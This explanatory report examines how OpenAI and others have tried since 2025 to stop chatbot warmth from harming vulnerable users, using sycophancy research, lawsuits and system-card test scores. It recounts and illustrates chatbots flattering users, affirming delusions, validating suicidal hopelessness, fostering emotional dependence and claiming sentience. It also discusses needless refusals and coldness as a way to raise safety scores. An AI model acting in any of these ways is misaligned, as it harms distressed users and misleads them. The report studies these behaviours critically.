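# How AI developers have tried to stop chatbot warmth from harming vulnerable users since 2025, and what the evidence shows

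## How training for warmth can harm vulnerable users

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to converse from enormous amounts of text. Developers give these models a friendly manner, and many people talk to them about private matters. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16% of US adults said they had used AI for companionship and 24% reported using chatbots for mental health. Some of these users have sensitive conversations, in which they show signs of distress, suicidal thinking, delusion, mania or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Harmful warmth is friendly, validating behaviour that leaves such a user worse off, for example by affirming a delusion or discouraging contact with other people.

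The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and withdrew it within days. Developers have since changed how they train, test and supervise their chatbots. Whether those changes reduced harm, and how much coldness and needless refusal they caused, depends first on why a friendly chatbot would do harm.

### From ratings to flattery

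A model trained only on general text can continue a sentence, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers then shape how it behaves towards users through further training, called post-training, much of which relies on human ratings. People read two responses to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which response people would pick. It then gives each of the chatbot's new responses a score, called the reward signal, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely.

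Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating users when accuracy or their own interests call for something else. Training on human ratings can encourage it, because people tend to like agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of rated responses by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then measured which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed the odds by more than about 6%. When the researchers optimised responses more strongly for high scores from the scoring model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

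Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which it rises. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for the procedure above.) In the idealised case, training reweights every possible response like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favors higher-scoring responses. Suppose a model is equally likely to endorse a user's false belief or to correct it, and endorsements score one point higher. Training then raises the endorsement rate from 50% to about 73% if β is 1, or to about 88% if β is 2. If corrections score higher instead, training reduces sycophancy by the same arithmetic. If the model almost never endorsed the belief before training, its endorsement rate barely changes in either case.

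Shapira and colleagues added wrong beliefs to factual questions, collected 64 responses to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting the top-scoring response from increasingly large batches raised sycophancy on those questions and lowered it on the rest. Commercial developers' own reward models may behave differently, and factual questions are very different from conversations with someone in crisis.

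Training can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody involved wants one. A rater may prefer the response that sounds more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. Either way, the rater doesn't learn what the user did next. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 and cited sycophancy as evidence that the company works to manipulate users and build dependency. The mathematics explains how sycophancy can arise by accident, but it can't settle this dispute because it doesn't show what a company does once it knows about the problem.

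### Three kinds of harm

In psychiatry, a delusion is a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not shift. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that the number plates on his street have been spelling out messages to him all week. If the chatbot replies that he has noticed a pattern most people would miss and offers to help him decode it, that is delusion reinforcement, because the reply treats the belief as true and adds to it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a subtler case, in which a user who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this for play and strengthen the belief by exploring it with him.

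Poor responses to suicidal thinking can be just as gentle. For example, a woman might write late at night that her family would be better off without her, and the chatbot might reply that her exhaustion makes complete sense and that nobody could blame her for wanting everything to stop. This reply is sympathetic, but it validates her hopelessness, doesn't ask whether she is safe tonight, and doesn't mention a crisis line or anyone she could call. Long conversations make this failure more likely. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

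Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Suppose a student mentions that he skipped a friend's birthday to keep chatting, and the chatbot replies that it treasures these evenings too and that few people understand him so well. One such reply probably does little harm, but he may lose the friend if the chatbot replies this way every night for three months.

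These harms call for different remedies. The man with the number plates needs honest disagreement. The woman needs a direct question and a route to help, and correcting her facts would do little for her. The student's trouble hardly shows in any single message, so a safeguard that checks messages one at a time will tend to miss it.

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who said chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots often acknowledged these feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. Conversations tended to continue for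 much longer after declarations of romantic interest or friendship, though the researchers did not establish whether affection prolongs conversations or develops as they continue. Because the study recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion, its figures can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

### The Oxford experiment on warmth

Chatbots can become overly agreeable for reasons other than human ratings. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in *Nature*, examines what happens when a developer tries to change only the tone.

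The three Oxford researchers took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the 3,667 responses in a warmer style. Its instructions, which appear in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to show empathy, validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend, while keeping every factual detail the same. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning, which involves no ratings, to train five models to imitate the rewritten responses: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

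Each model answered the same questions before and after its warmth training. The researchers drew 500 questions each from tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions and medical knowledge, and added 125 on conspiracy theories. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, graded the answers, and human annotators checked a sample of its grades. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want to hear* gives an example in which a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model corrected the user, while the warm model called the idea an "intriguing piece of history" and claimed that declassified documents supported it.

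The paper's headline figure is that the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models'. The averages in the paper are lower, so the top of that range can only describe particular models and conditions. On plain questions, error rates rose by 8.6 points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase across all tasks and models was 7.43 points. That is still large, because the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, making the relative increase about 60%.

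The researchers also added a sentence or two to the same questions, so that the user disclosed a feeling, deferred to the chatbot or stated a wrong answer as a belief. The gap between warm and original models moved with what the user disclosed:

| Content of the user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.43 |
| Question with an emotion (average of sadness, anger and happiness) | 8.87 |
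| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with deference to the chatbot | 5.24 |
| Question with a false belief | 11 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. This gap changed significantly when users expressed sadness, but not when they expressed anger or happiness. Many people in sensitive conversations are both sad and mistaken about something.

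To test whether any retraining on this material would have done the same damage, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Shorter answers did not explain the result, because warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate after an adjustment for length. When the researchers instructed the three models to be warm without retraining them, accuracy also fell, but the losses were smaller and less consistent.

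The before-and-after comparison and the cold controls are good evidence that this way of adding warmth causes errors. They support the university's broader claim, that warmth itself is the cause, a little less well. Two of the five models had no cold counterpart, and the cold style was also more direct, which might by itself encourage a model to correct people. More worryingly for developers, a company relying on ordinary tests would have seen little reason to hold back a warm model. Warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well in mathematics and broad knowledge, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

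The study shows that commercial chatbots could carry this risk but does not measure its size. Companies may use more elaborate post-training, including rewards for accuracy, and ChatGPT users never used the retrained GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the original GPT-4o from the consumer app in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The main tests used questions with checkable answers, so they did not cover suicidal conversations or attachment that grows over months, and no vulnerable people took part. Ibrahim and colleagues add that messages combining emotion, personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare in practice. But their training material was fairly ordinary and less intimate than what companion apps may use, and they expect many makers of such apps to rely on similar fine-tuning.

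They do not claim that every method of making a chatbot warm must reduce its accuracy. Training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, might preserve both warmth and accuracy. Whether it does is an open question, and much of what developers have tried since 2025 depends on the answer.

### The Raine case and the pressure on developers

Public pressure came well before the *Nature* paper. In June 2025 *The New York Times* published a report by Kashmir Hill, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, about people whom ChatGPT's answers had sent "spiraling". On 26 August, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, among other claims. The parents say that ChatGPT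 validated and encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also accuse it of systematically isolating him from the people he loved. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how severe the conversations had become and did not end them.

OpenAI published its account of failing safeguards the same day. It wrote that it had planned to wait until after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to share more now. It contested the claims in court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its defence that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, and that it did not cause his death.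 A chatbot can repeatedly refer a user to help and still give harmful replies in the same chat history, so the number of referrals does not by itself answer the parents' allegation. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, and in December 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The measures that developers introduced or extended in this period were:

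- tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance before a model's release;
- retraining on responses that clinicians had defined as appropriate;
- safe-completion training, which judges the answer and not only the request;
- classifiers, models that sort messages into categories, to detect distress within and across conversations;
- routers that pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer;
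- parental controls, age prediction and alerts to trusted people.

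## Testing for sycophancy and emotional reliance before release

OpenAI tested the April 2025 update before releasing it, and most of the results were good, but none of its tests measured whether the model had become too eager to please. Over the next year and a half, the company built several such tests and published many of the scores, which mostly rose but sometimes fell when a new model came out.

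### The update of April 2025

The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that staff had tested separately, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and greater use of user feedback. For the feedback, OpenAI used ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each response as an additional reward signal.

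Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A useful signal can do harm if it is weighted too heavily. In an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour the flattering reply by 1.5 points. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, the honest reply still wins by half a point. If they make up half, the flattering reply wins by a quarter of a point, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. OpenAI added that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

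OpenAI then tested the new model in four ways. In offline evaluations, it ran the model on fixed sets of test conversations to measure skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. In safety evaluations, it mainly tested whether the model would help a malicious user do harm, but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff chatted with the model to judge how it felt to use, which they called a "vibe check". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one.

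OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it, and some worried more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company weighed the good test results against a few testers' impressions and decided to release the model.

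OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

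The A/B test was very unlikely to catch this problem. It measured whether people liked the new model's replies, and the developer had just used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model to produce replies that people liked. If the chatbot had praised a user's angry message to his brother, the user would probably have pressed thumbs-up before sending the message.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, wrote that the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. He was also surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data this way before. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents such feedback as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, so what was new in April may have been the extra reward signal rather than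 the use of thumbs data itself.

### The changes OpenAI promised

In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI committed itself to:

- adding tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- treating problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good;
- giving hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
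- improving its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- sometimes letting volunteers try a model before its release;
- checking more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave;
- announcing even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The second promise mattered most because it would have allowed OpenAI to stop the April update over testers' unease. Until then, the company's safety evaluations could stop a launch over dangerous content, but it described its review of general behaviour as less formal.

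In its first statement OpenAI had also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help with advice that people come to regret, but less with emotional reliance, because someone who has given up friends for a chatbot may remain satisfied with it for months. To find such cases, a developer has to define harmful behaviour in advance and test for it directly.

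### How a release test works

The developer first needs a set of test conversations. OpenAI bases its own on difficult examples from real ChatGPT conversations and builds them around cases that its existing models handled poorly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), they are typically very long, and the earlier turns already contain bad replies from past models. (A system card is the safety testing report that OpenAI publishes with a new model.) For example, the man who finds messages in number plates might be forty messages into a chat in which an older model has told him that he is on to something. The new model has to write the next reply, and can either keep encouraging him or contradict what appear to be its own earlier words.

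OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the two tests most relevant to harmful warmth. One checks for replies that break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The other, called "mental health", uses conversations in which the user may be showing signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. Suicide and self-harm have separate tests. An LLM judge reads each reply and checks whether OpenAI's policies disallow it.

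The resulting score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the share of replies in which the judge found nothing that the policy disallows. A reply can pass without being kind or useful. A stiff sentence and a phone number might well pass as a reply to the woman who writes late at night that her family would be better off without her. A developer could therefore raise this score by making its chatbot colder, and readers couldn't tell from the score alone.

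Outsiders can't check much of this. Commenting on the GPT-5.1 scores, Willison complained that OpenAI gives almost no detail about its tests beyond the category names. The judge also makes mistakes. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, traces some apparent failures in other safety tests to the grader. The standard itself is also contested. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A score of 0.98 measures compliance with OpenAI's policy as the judge applies it, so a psychiatrist might still object to more than 2% of the model's replies.

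### Why hard tests don't give everyday error rates

OpenAI repeatedly warns in its system cards that error rates on these tests do not represent average production traffic. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on hard conversations involving harassment, meaning nearly 18% of its replies failed. OpenAI also took a broad sample of recent conversations, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of all replies might break the same harassment policy. This rate is some 300 times lower, mostly because few conversations involve anything close to harassment. OpenAI calls the sampling method experimental and says its estimates can be significantly biased.

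The way developers choose hard cases also distorts comparisons between models. If a model mishandles one sensitive conversation in a hundred, and a test is made up entirely of those failures, that model will score close to zero. A new model that also fails once in a hundred conversations, but on different ones, will score close to 100% without being any safer. OpenAI's tests are probably less extreme, but a large gain over the model whose failures were used to build the test will usually overstate the improvement. Comparisons between two later models are fairer, because the test wasn't built from either one's failures.

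OpenAI relies on online measurement to estimate how often bad replies occur in real traffic, often during an A/B test. Emotionally reliant messages are rare, which makes it hard to compare models. The company estimated in October 2025 that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so an A/B test covering a million messages would include about 300 of them. If the old model gave nine bad replies to these messages and the new model gave twelve, the difference could easily be due to chance.

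### The first sycophancy scores

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores from the kind of sycophancy test the company had lacked in April. OpenAI had also changed the training, scoring the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled production traffic and using the score as a reward signal. On the offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

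The comparison is demanding in one respect, because the baseline was a later GPT-4o, not the April update that OpenAI had already withdrawn. The online result also came from a random sample of replies to real users, so it doesn't depend on a selection of hard cases. But the figures are relative, and without the original rate they don't show how many sycophantic replies remained. Training a model on a sycophancy score and then reporting its sycophancy score is also risky, because the model can learn to avoid only what a particular judge penalizes. A human check of the sampled replies would have been stronger evidence.

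GPT-5's fast model flattered users less after being trained specifically against sycophancy, but it still often gave replies that OpenAI's policies disallowed when a user showed signs of psychosis or mania. When OpenAI later ran its new mental health test on the 15 August version of the model, about three in four replies failed. OpenAI had looked for conversations that existing models handled badly, which partly explains the failure rate. In the August system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it was still studying emotional dependency and distress, and that they were hard to measure.

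### Two new tests and their scores

On 27 October 2025, six months after the rollback, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future releases. It had already used both tests, each with more than 1,000 conversations, to evaluate its 3 October update. OpenAI had retrained the model for that update with clinicians' help, and it scored far higher than the August version.

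The table shows the two scores in the later cards. "Instant" models are the fast ones that handle most chats, and "Thinking" models are reasoning models. The first two columns of scores come from the original test, which used fixed conversations. OpenAI reported them in November and December 2025. The last two come from a newer test with simulated users, which OpenAI introduced in March 2026. Higher scores are better, and a dash means these cards contain no score.

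| Model | Mental health (fixed) | Emotional reliance (fixed) | Mental health (simulated) | Emotional reliance (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August 2025 | 0.251 | 0.688 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October 2025 | 0.944 | 0.986 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.832 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.995 | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | – | 0.985 | 0.992 |
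| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.812 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 | 0.753 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.915 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | – | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0.981 | 0.981 |

Small differences in scores between system cards mean little, and comparisons within a single card are more reliable. In October OpenAI gave the August model a score of 0.507 for emotional reliance, and in November it gave the same model 0.688. The company had said that the new tests might evolve, and the 18-point change suggests that they did.

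The clearest decline in test results came with GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025, which OpenAI described as "more conversational" than its predecessor. Failures rose from 5.6 to 11.7 per 100 replies on the mental health test and from 1.4 to 5.5 on the emotional reliance test. If the tests still held about 1,000 conversations each, chance alone would rarely produce increases this large. OpenAI called both regressions slight and pointed out that the model still did much better than the August version. Its early online measurements suggested slightly better results on mental health and worse results on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence.

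This is consistent with the Oxford experiment on warmth but is only weak support for it, because OpenAI had also changed how GPT-5.1 Instant follows instructions and let it decide when to reason before answering. Either change could have affected the scores. The results were also different when OpenAI next tried for a smoother manner, with GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, by aiming to reduce needless caveats and conversational dead ends. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the model's emotional reliance score improved from 0.952 to 0.992, while its mental health score fell from 1.000 to 0.985. Its self-harm score fell from 0.920 to 0.911 on the simulated test and from 0.923 to 0.895 on the fixed one. So a more relaxed style doesn't always increase emotional reliance, at least as OpenAI's judge measures it.

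GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, between these two. Its Instant model almost never failed the fixed mental health test, while 8.5% of the Thinking model's replies still failed. OpenAI reported that the GPT-5.2 models "especially improve" on emotional reliance as well. The Thinking model's score did rise, from 0.785 to 0.955, but the Instant model's slipped from 0.945 to 0.938, a difference small enough to be noise.

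### When the test changed

The fixed test has a weakness because the user's messages stay the same whatever the model writes. A real person whose delusion is gently questioned might get angry, change the subject or ask again in a different way. In the test introduced with GPT-5.3 Instant, another program plays the user and responds to what the model writes. OpenAI describes these simulated users as realistic but adversarial, meaning they try to draw out bad replies. The judge examines all of the model's replies in the conversation, and the score is the share that comply with policy.

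This comes closer to how the harm develops in long conversations, but the new score is easy to misread. If each simulated conversation had 20 replies and GPT-5.5's failures, at a score of 0.981, were spread randomly across them, about a third of conversations would contain at least one bad reply. If the failures were clustered, fewer conversations would be affected, but each affected user would receive more bad replies.

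OpenAI calls the simulated test more rigorous than the old one, but the scores don't clearly show that it is harder. Four models in the table have results from both tests, giving eight pairs of scores. The models did better with simulated users in five pairs, worse in two, and the same in one. One reason may be that the old test graded only the final reply, after the conversation had already gone wrong, while the new score also counts easier replies from earlier in the conversation.

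GPT-5.2 Instant scored a perfect 1.000 for mental health in OpenAI's first published results from the new test. Scores this close to the maximum leave room to detect a serious decline but not much improvement. GPT-5.5 did worse on self-harm than GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its score with simulated users fell from 0.977 to 0.937, so its failure rate nearly tripled, and its score on the fixed self-harm test fell from 0.987 to 0.959. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no progress in the model's scores for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and objected that they measured only whether the model had broken OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports results largely comparable to those of GPT-5.3 Instant, with a drop in the emotional reliance score that was not statistically significant.

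OpenAI changed its measurement again in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI advises against comparing the new results directly with those in older cards, so they can't simply be added to the table. It reports that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, on all its safety evaluations. A separate set of tests for users under 18 includes emotional reliance, and Astra improved on Sol there too. OpenAI ran the main tests without the extra safeguards used in ChatGPT, so they measure the model's own behaviour.

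Astra's tests also make it somewhat harder for a model to score well by being cold. OpenAI plotted how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones, including requests on sensitive topics that are easy to misread. A model that became safer simply by refusing more would score lower on helpfulness. Astra did better on both measures than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive or judgemental caveats. Other new tests use conversations about self-harm in which the model has to infer the user's intent from the whole exchange because no single message reveals it. These tests are closer to the situations that worried clinicians and families, but all of the results come from OpenAI, which built the model.

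### Whether a bad score has stopped a release

After the April incident, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch. GPT-5.1 Instant was an early test of that promise. OpenAI knew the model did worse than the existing one on both tests it had just made standard, but released it anyway and promised to investigate further and improve safeguards where needed. It also released GPT-5.3 Instant despite lower self-harm scores. It said online testing had shown no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, and that it would look into why the two kinds of test gave different results.

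These decisions can be defended, because the offline tests concentrate on near-worst cases and GPT-5.1 Instant was still far safer on them than the model ChatGPT users had in August. OpenAI had also learned from April, and this time used the A/B test to measure harmful replies as well as whether people liked the model. But it admitted that the online measurements were too imprecise to settle the matter, and on emotional reliance they pointed in the same direction as the drop in the offline score. OpenAI gave no pass mark in either card, so outsiders can't tell how low a score would have delayed the launch.

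The tests may have influenced the next model. GPT-5.2 Instant reversed the drop in mental health scores within a month, and OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5.1 had scored lower, but people used GPT-5.1 in the meantime. The cards also can't show how often a test has blocked a release, since OpenAI publishes them for models it has decided to release. If a candidate failed and was trained further, the cards would show at most a better score for the model eventually released.

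## Retraining on responses defined by clinicians

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's default model with a retrained GPT-5 Instant, which did much better than its August predecessor on the new tests. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August, OpenAI had conceded that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and said that more than 90 physicians had helped it write rubrics for judging complex conversations. Three weeks later it promised an update that would bring users showing such signs back to reality. The updated model would tell the man who felt invincible after two sleepless nights that lack of sleep is dangerous, and would recommend rest before he did anything else.

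### From written guides to a retrained model

OpenAI describes a five-step process in which its staff define the possible harms, measure them with test conversations and real traffic, check their definitions with outside experts, retrain the model and adjust the product, and then measure again.

The process relies on what OpenAI calls taxonomies, each a detailed guide to recognising one kind of sensitive conversation and telling good responses from bad ones. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis (losing touch with reality), mania (abnormally high energy and confidence, often with very little sleep) and milder signs such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It reasoned that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. The emotional reliance taxonomy separates healthy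 use from exclusive attachment, so a student who enjoys chatting in the evenings should be classed differently from one who skips a friend's birthday to chat. OpenAI's post summarises the taxonomies but does not reproduce them.

The clinicians came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them worked on sensitive conversations, and each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal responses to mental health prompts, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, or advising on the general approach. OpenAI doesn't say how many did each job, so the number who wrote responses, or who rated them, could be much smaller than 170.

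OpenAI then post-trained the model, but it does not describe how. It may have trained the model to imitate the clinicians' ideal responses, used a grader's scores as a reward signal, or done both. OpenAI says only that the taxonomies help it teach the model and track its performance. This matters for interpreting the results, because OpenAI tested the model against the same taxonomies it used for training.

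### The responses OpenAI wanted

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the public version of these rules. The company revised it on 27 October to cover delusions, mania and users' ties to other people. The rules on delusions and mania and the rules on ties to other people both have "root" authority, so neither users nor companies building on the model can switch them off.

On delusions, the model should affirm what the user feels without affirming or escalating a belief that has no basis and might lead to distress. In one example, a user writes that newscasters on television can read his thoughts. In the bad response, the model agrees that they seem to and asks whether it happens more on certain channels. In the good response, it explains that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences and asks about times when he was thinking something that the newscasters didn't mention. If the user adds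 that the newscasters are starting to stress him out, the model should go further by saying that such experiences can be a symptom of stress, suggesting he talk to a clinician or someone he trusts, and giving a crisis line in case he feels unsafe.

OpenAI treats mania in a similar way. In one example, a user who has not slept for two nights says he feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The model should acknowledge his energy, point out the lack of sleep and encourage him to talk to someone before he decides. Finding the flights counts as a violation, though the same request would be ordinary from most users.

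The rules on attachment still allow a good deal of warmth. If a user asks whether it is all right to have romantic feelings for the chatbot, the model should say that closeness is natural, and that it is fine as long as it doesn't make her withdraw from her own life. The model must not say that she is special to it or that it understands her as others never could. If a user wants to stop talking to all his friends, the model should sympathise and suggest telling them how he feels.

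The rules also forbid some cold responses. If a user discloses suicidal thoughts, the model violates the rules if it opens by saying it isn't a therapist and gives a phone number, or if it changes the subject. OpenAI's written rules therefore asked for both warmth and honesty, a combination the Oxford study had not ruled out.

Good and bad responses can be hard to tell apart. The approved answer about the newscasters begins "it really seems like you've noticed a strong link", which a deluded person could easily take as agreement. In another sample, from the post about the update, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and the model contradicts him outright: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." The difference in distress may justify the difference in approach, but a clinician could reasonably prefer either. The blog post *AI Craziness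 Mitigation Efforts* similarly complains that in many of the *Model Spec*'s examples the desired behaviour doesn't seem much better than the undesired. It also objects that OpenAI printed only the new model's answers, without the old model's for comparison.

### Three measurements of the same update

OpenAI estimated the effect in production traffic, asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate responses to difficult conversations, and had an automated grader score more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The last column of the table below is calculated from the compliance rates.

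| Area | Fall in non-compliant responses in production traffic | Fall in undesired responses, rated by clinicians | Compliance on the automated test | Fall in failures on the automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Older model in the comparison* | *GPT-5 of 15 August* | *GPT-4o* | *GPT-5 of 15 August* | *GPT-5 of 15 August* |
| Mental health (psychosis, mania, delusions) | 65% | 39% (n=677) | 27% to 92% | 89% |
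| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (n=630) | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n=507) | 50% to 97% | 94% |

On the automated mental health test, failures fell from 73 to 8 per 100 responses, a drop of 89%. For suicide and self-harm, they fell from 23 to 9 per 100, and for emotional reliance, from 50 to 3.

OpenAI's headline claim, a reduction of 65 to 80%, comes from the production estimates. These matter most to users because they concern real conversations, but the reduction is hard to attribute to the retraining alone. OpenAI wrote that it saw the fall for suicide and self-harm as it rolled out "additional safeguards and the improved model", so other measures contributed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also record that on 3 October it changed which model received sensitive conversations. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so a 65% fall could mean that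 bad responses dropped from 20% of these conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

OpenAI also built a test of long conversations, where its safeguards had been weakest, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. The chart it published with this estimate covers conversations in which users ask for self-harm instructions, but not those in which a chatbot gradually comes to agree that a user's situation is hopeless.

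### Why the clinicians saw a smaller improvement

The clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses in mental health conversations than with GPT-4o, while the automated grader found 89% fewer failures than with the earlier GPT-5. The different baselines make this gap harder to explain, because OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 already gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October model then cut the remaining ones by 65%, as the production estimate suggests, it would give about 26% as many as GPT-4o (0.75 × 0.35). The clinicians should therefore have found about 74% fewer.

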